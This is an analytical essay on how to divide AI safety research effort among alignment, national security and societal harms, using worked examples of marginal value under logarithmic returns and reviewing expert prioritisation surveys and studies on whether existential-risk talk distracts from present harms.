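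If *w*/*R* is higher in one area than in another, moving a unit of effort from the second area to the first increases the total benefit. The best split makes *w*/*R* equal in every area, so that no move helps. Each area's share of the effort then equals its share of the total weight.

An area should therefore get more than half of the effort only if its weight is greater than the other two combined. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, for example, the area with the largest weight should get only 40%.

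### A worked example

Suppose the field has 100 units of effort, and that alignment has a weight of 5, national security 3 and societal harms 2.

| Area | Weight | Present effort | Marginal value | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 5 | 60 | 0.083 | 50 |
| National security | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | 20 |

The next unit of effort does more than three times as much good in national security as in alignment, even though alignment has the larger weight. National security should get more effort until it has 30 units, when the marginal value is 0.10 in all three areas.

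Suppose enthusiasts push national security past 30 units to 51, leaving 35 for alignment and 14 for societal harms. The next unit of security work is then worth 0.059, while the value of the next unit of alignment work has risen to 0.143. The field still does more good than it did at the start, but the gain is only about 42% of what it would have been at 30 units. People who compared the new split with the old one would see an improvement and might conclude that it was right to let national security dominate.

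### Alignment work that also protects the state

Some alignment research also makes states safer, for instance by preventing a military system from exceeding the limits set by its commander. Suppose each unit of alignment work counts as a quarter of a unit of security work. Security then has an effective 25 units (10 + 60/4), so its marginal value falls to 3/25, or 0.12. One more unit of alignment work is worth 0.083 for alignment plus a quarter of 0.12 for security, or about 0.113.

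National security still comes first, but by a narrow margin. If alignment work counted for more than about 27% of a unit, the next unit should go to alignment. The best split also changes, to about 67 units for alignment, 13 for national security and 20 for societal harms, so national security would need only about three more units than it has.

Nobody has measured this fraction, and it probably varies a lot by project. A method for finding hidden goals might also detect an enemy's tampering, so it could count almost fully as security work. Research that makes weapons follow orders more exactly could help one state while making its rival less secure.

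### Other weights

People who disagree about the risks will choose different weights. With the same present effort, and ignoring any overlap between the areas, some alternatives are:

| Weights (alignment, security, societal harms) | Area that should get the next unit | Best share for security |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | Alignment | 10% |
| 2, 1, 7 | Societal harms | 10% |
| 2, 3, 5 | National security | 30% |
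| 4, 4, 2 | National security | 40% |
| 3, 6, 1 | National security | 60% |

If the other two weights stay at 5 and 2, national security should get the next unit of research effort whenever its weight is above 0.83, but a majority only if its weight is above 7. Anyone who puts the weight between those thresholds should want more security research, but not a majority. If alignment work counts as a quarter of a unit of security work, the thresholds rise to about 2.8 and 10.3. Someone unsure of the weights can therefore be fairly confident that national security shouldn't have a majority, and somewhat less confident that it should get the next unit.

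Where the next unit of effort should go also depends on how much effort each area already receives. Defence ministries may do a lot of safety testing in secret. If that testing brought the effort on national security from 10 units to 40, the marginal value of more work there would be 0.075, and alignment would come first.

The ranking also depends on how the areas are divided. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Suppose one unit of the work on societal harms deals with deskilling, which has a weight of 0.5. Its marginal value is 0.5, well above national security's 0.30, while the rest of the work on societal harms is worth only 0.052. Comparing "deskilling" with "national security" would therefore favour work on societal harms, but comparing "societal harms" with "crisis stability" would favour work on national security,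 so the fairest comparison is between projects of similar size.

### Fixed budgets and interchangeable people

The example assumes that effort can go to any research area. A defence ministry's money often can't be moved this way, because the ministry would never have paid for research on hiring software. Security research funded with that money takes little funding from other areas, but it may still take their staff. If the ministry hires an experienced alignment researcher, the field gains 0.30 and loses 0.083 in the example. If it trains a physicist who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, the field loses nothing.

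Work that nobody does now may still get done later. Cotton-Barratt says a funder should therefore count only the extra progress a grant produces at each future date, rather than the full value of the discovery. Suppose a grant means that a test for battlefield software is ready in 2028 instead of 2030. The grant is worth a great deal if armies deploy the software in 2028, but very little if they wait until 2032.

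Researchers aren't interchangeable either. 80,000 Hours thinks that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as a typical person in it. In the example, an alignment researcher does more good by moving to national security only if she would be at least 28% as productive there as in alignment (0.083/0.30). Someone who designs tests for language models could probably reach that level by testing how the models escalate crises, but someone who proves theorems about learning might not, at least for the first few years.

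### Other patterns of returns

Returns don't have to be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt expects them to be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower near its end, and cites a study that found a square-root pattern in new fields. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but used a curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell on which marginal value is *w*/*R*^0.375, which falls more slowly as effort grows.

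If the gentler curve applied to AI safety, the next unit of effort should still go to national security, but its margin over alignment would be only about 17%. Its best share would fall from 30% to 19%, and alignment's would rise to 74%. National security would need a weight of only about 5.2, instead of 7, to deserve a majority, so the requirement that it outweigh the other two areas combined depends on logarithmic returns. Someone who thinks it should get a majority could avoid that requirement by showing that security research keeps its value as it grows, but national security's weight would still have to be higher than alignment's.

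*Against neglectedness* objects to the whole framework because some problems yield almost nothing until someone finishes them. A method for inspecting a rival's AI might be an example. If it takes 20 units of effort to develop and a half-finished version is easy to fool, one unit achieves nothing by itself, but 20 achieve a lot. A funder should then pay for all of it or none of it, rather than ask where the next unit should go.

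*Against neglectedness* also criticizes the framework because two of its terms cancel out. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in effort each appear in both a numerator and a denominator, so only the good done per extra person remains. This is true but not a serious problem, because the factors can be easier to estimate separately, just as it's easier to estimate a shop's income from its number of customers and what each one spends.

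A better objection in the same essay is that counts of effort can include people who work against each other. Climate campaigners who promote nuclear power and those who oppose it both add to the count, which makes climate change look less neglected. Similarly, spending on faster autonomous weapons shouldn't count as effort to make them less dangerous.

### Research that does harm

Positive weights can't represent research that makes things worse. Suppose a security programme has ten projects. Nine prevent 100 expected deaths each, but the tenth, a better detector of nuclear-armed submarines, causes 1,000 because rivals respond by putting their missiles on alert. The programme adds a net 100 expected deaths, while a funder who rejects the detector prevents 900. National security's weight therefore depends on who picks the projects, and a funder who cares about every country's safety may pick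 differently from a defence ministry.

Alignment research can also do harm if it speeds up AI development. One commenter on Lee's open letter, which calls for much more spending on alignment, objected that this spending would obviously cause such acceleration. Lee replied that an extra $1 billion for each would multiply alignment funding by five to ten but increase spending on AI capabilities by less than 1%. This answers the objection only if money buys progress in alignment about as reliably as it buys capability. Lee also assumes that the two kinds of research are separate, although companies often use alignment methods to improve their products.

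### Do the areas compete for attention?

Critics often say that research on extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

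The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people always considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, though, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

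This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public stop worrying about discrimination or lost jobs. But people can worry about several risks at once, while money a ministry spends on one risk can't also be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, uses the experiments to argue that concerns about AI don't crowd each other out in general, but the experiments can't support a claim that broad.

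The distraction argument depends on several causal claims that could be wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

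Britain's AI Security Institute cut back its work on societal harms, but not on alignment, when it changed its name, which is some evidence that research priorities really do compete.

Safety and ethics research show less sign of competing at academic conferences. Safety papers have overtaken ethics papers at ten of them, but the number of ethics papers in 2025 was still about 70% above the 2020 to 2025 average. A growing field can add people to both areas, but an institute with a fixed budget and a short list of aims has to leave something out.

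### How experts have set priorities

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, come closest to applying the framework. They interviewed five specialists and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects in AI security. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list and scored each project's importance. Seven others judged how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing work on it. The final list had 68 projects. The formula was:

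cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Importance divided by effort plays roughly the role of *w*, and the number of existing projects plus one plays the role of *R*. The scores give very different rankings depending on whether one looks at importance or cost-effectiveness:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
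| Secure computing to protect model weights and code in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy ranked highest for importance, but a public hub of guidance was about 13 times as cost-effective because it would be easy to build and few people were working on it. A government that read only the importance scores would start with the deterrence strategy, but a small charity with a few programmers should probably build the hub.

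These scores are less precise than they look. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If ten people all give a project a 4, it scores 10. If three of them give it a 5 instead, it scores 37. A few enthusiastic participants can therefore raise a project's score a lot. Measuring existing effort by counting projects also gives a team of two the same weight as a team of 200, and it leaves out secret work.

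Some contributors also had a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits, and both scored well on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and had independent reviewers look for bias. Even if the scores are right, they only compare AI security projects with one another, so they can't show whether that field deserves money more than alignment or arms control does.

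Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The five risks the experts rated most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The list doesn't favour any one of the three areas, because it includes national-security risks and societal harms, and "dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and misalignment.

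The experts also estimated the risks in a world that had adopted pragmatic safeguards. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% without the safeguards and no more than 10% with them. For weapons and cyberattacks, their estimates were above 10% in both cases. These estimates give some idea of which risks people can reduce, but they are about the effect of policies rather than of research.

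Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard that advises organisations to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. Lee applies a similar rule in arguing that a country whose military budget is 8,000 times its alignment budget must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. If returns are logarithmic, this inference holds only if effort reduces both dangers equally well. A commenter on Lee's letter asked what the money for alignment would buy, which depends on how tractable the problem is and can't be determined from the size of the risk.

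*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security. It ranked the areas by the product of the two, based on how much $10 million would reduce severe harms. Its definition favours work that can produce usable results within two years, so a treaty inspection method that took ten years would rank low even if it eventually prevented a war.

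| Exercise | Importance | Tractability | Existing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | Scored | Scored as the effort a project would take | Counted public projects |
| Saeri and colleagues | Scored as severity and likelihood | Partly, by comparing worlds with and without safeguards | Not included |
| *Expert Survey* | Scored | Scored for $10 million of funding | Not a separate factor |

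Other groups have set priorities by agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined earlier research agendas with comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba. It added societal resilience to its main research areas because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. Its priorities include research on cyberattacks, biological weapons, mental health and loss of control over AI.

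Agreement between American and Chinese researchers is valuable because it identifies work that rivals could share. It may also exclude work that benefits one country at another's expense, and leaving that work out would help international security. But contributors can usually agree more easily to add a topic than to drop one, so a consensus is a poor guide to which research should lose funding.

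The 2026 consensus contains useful judgements about tractability. Its contributors think the science on child sexual abuse material and other image-based abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and durable safeguards. Such abuse could therefore be a very important problem that one more research paper would do little to reduce.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts about 400 research questions by four possible futures, including an American race for advanced AI and a world where states deter one another by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction, and favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They argue that the same means would help against terrorism and instability between states. If they are right, some of the best projects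 belong to both alignment and national security, and could go unfunded if the money is first divided between the two areas.

### Advice for funders

The best shares describe the whole field, so a single funder's budget doesn't need to match them. In the worked example, a funder with 5 new units should give them all to national security, where the marginal value would still be 0.20 afterwards. A funder with 40 new units should give about 31 to national security, 9 to alignment and none to societal harms. National security would receive 78% of the new money but have less than 30% of the field's total effort.

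Funders should also tell each other their plans. If two of them notice the gap and each put 20 units into national security, the area will end up with 50, and an extra unit there will do less good than in either of the other two. A funder could start with grants for crisis stability and unofficial talks between rivals, then check each year whether it is still finding good projects to fund. It should probably also keep some money for research on how governments could misuse AI.

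### Advice for governments

A government can often do more by giving researchers access than by giving them money. Suppose it let independent researchers test some of its military software, and this doubled the tractability of security research. The marginal value in the example would rise from 0.30 to 0.60 without any new spending. The best share for national security would rise from 30% to 46% (6/13) because researchers could solve more of the problem.

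A government should spend on enforcement instead of research where methods for preventing a harm already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Requiring companies to use those methods might achieve more than another grant to improve them.

Governments should also be careful about how they weigh risks, since a ministry may overlook harm abroad. If another department had to estimate how a rival would react before the ministry could fund a project, the government would be more likely to notice if the project could make everyone less safe.

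### Advice for individual researchers

A researcher should start from her own options rather than the field's averages. If she is three times as productive as a typical colleague in alignment but would be typical in national security, staying is worth 0.25 and moving is worth 0.30. These numbers are too uncertain for such a small difference to justify a move, especially if she would spend a year retraining.

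A researcher can test her fit for national-security work with a three-month joint project, such as measuring whether a commercial model gives consistent advice in a simulated crisis. Someone who studies overreliance on welfare software could repeat an experiment with military cadets. Before accepting a permanent post, she should ask whether she could publish her methods and whether the employer would otherwise hire someone just as good. If it would, her contribution is only the difference between their work in the post, plus whatever the other person does elsewhere instead.
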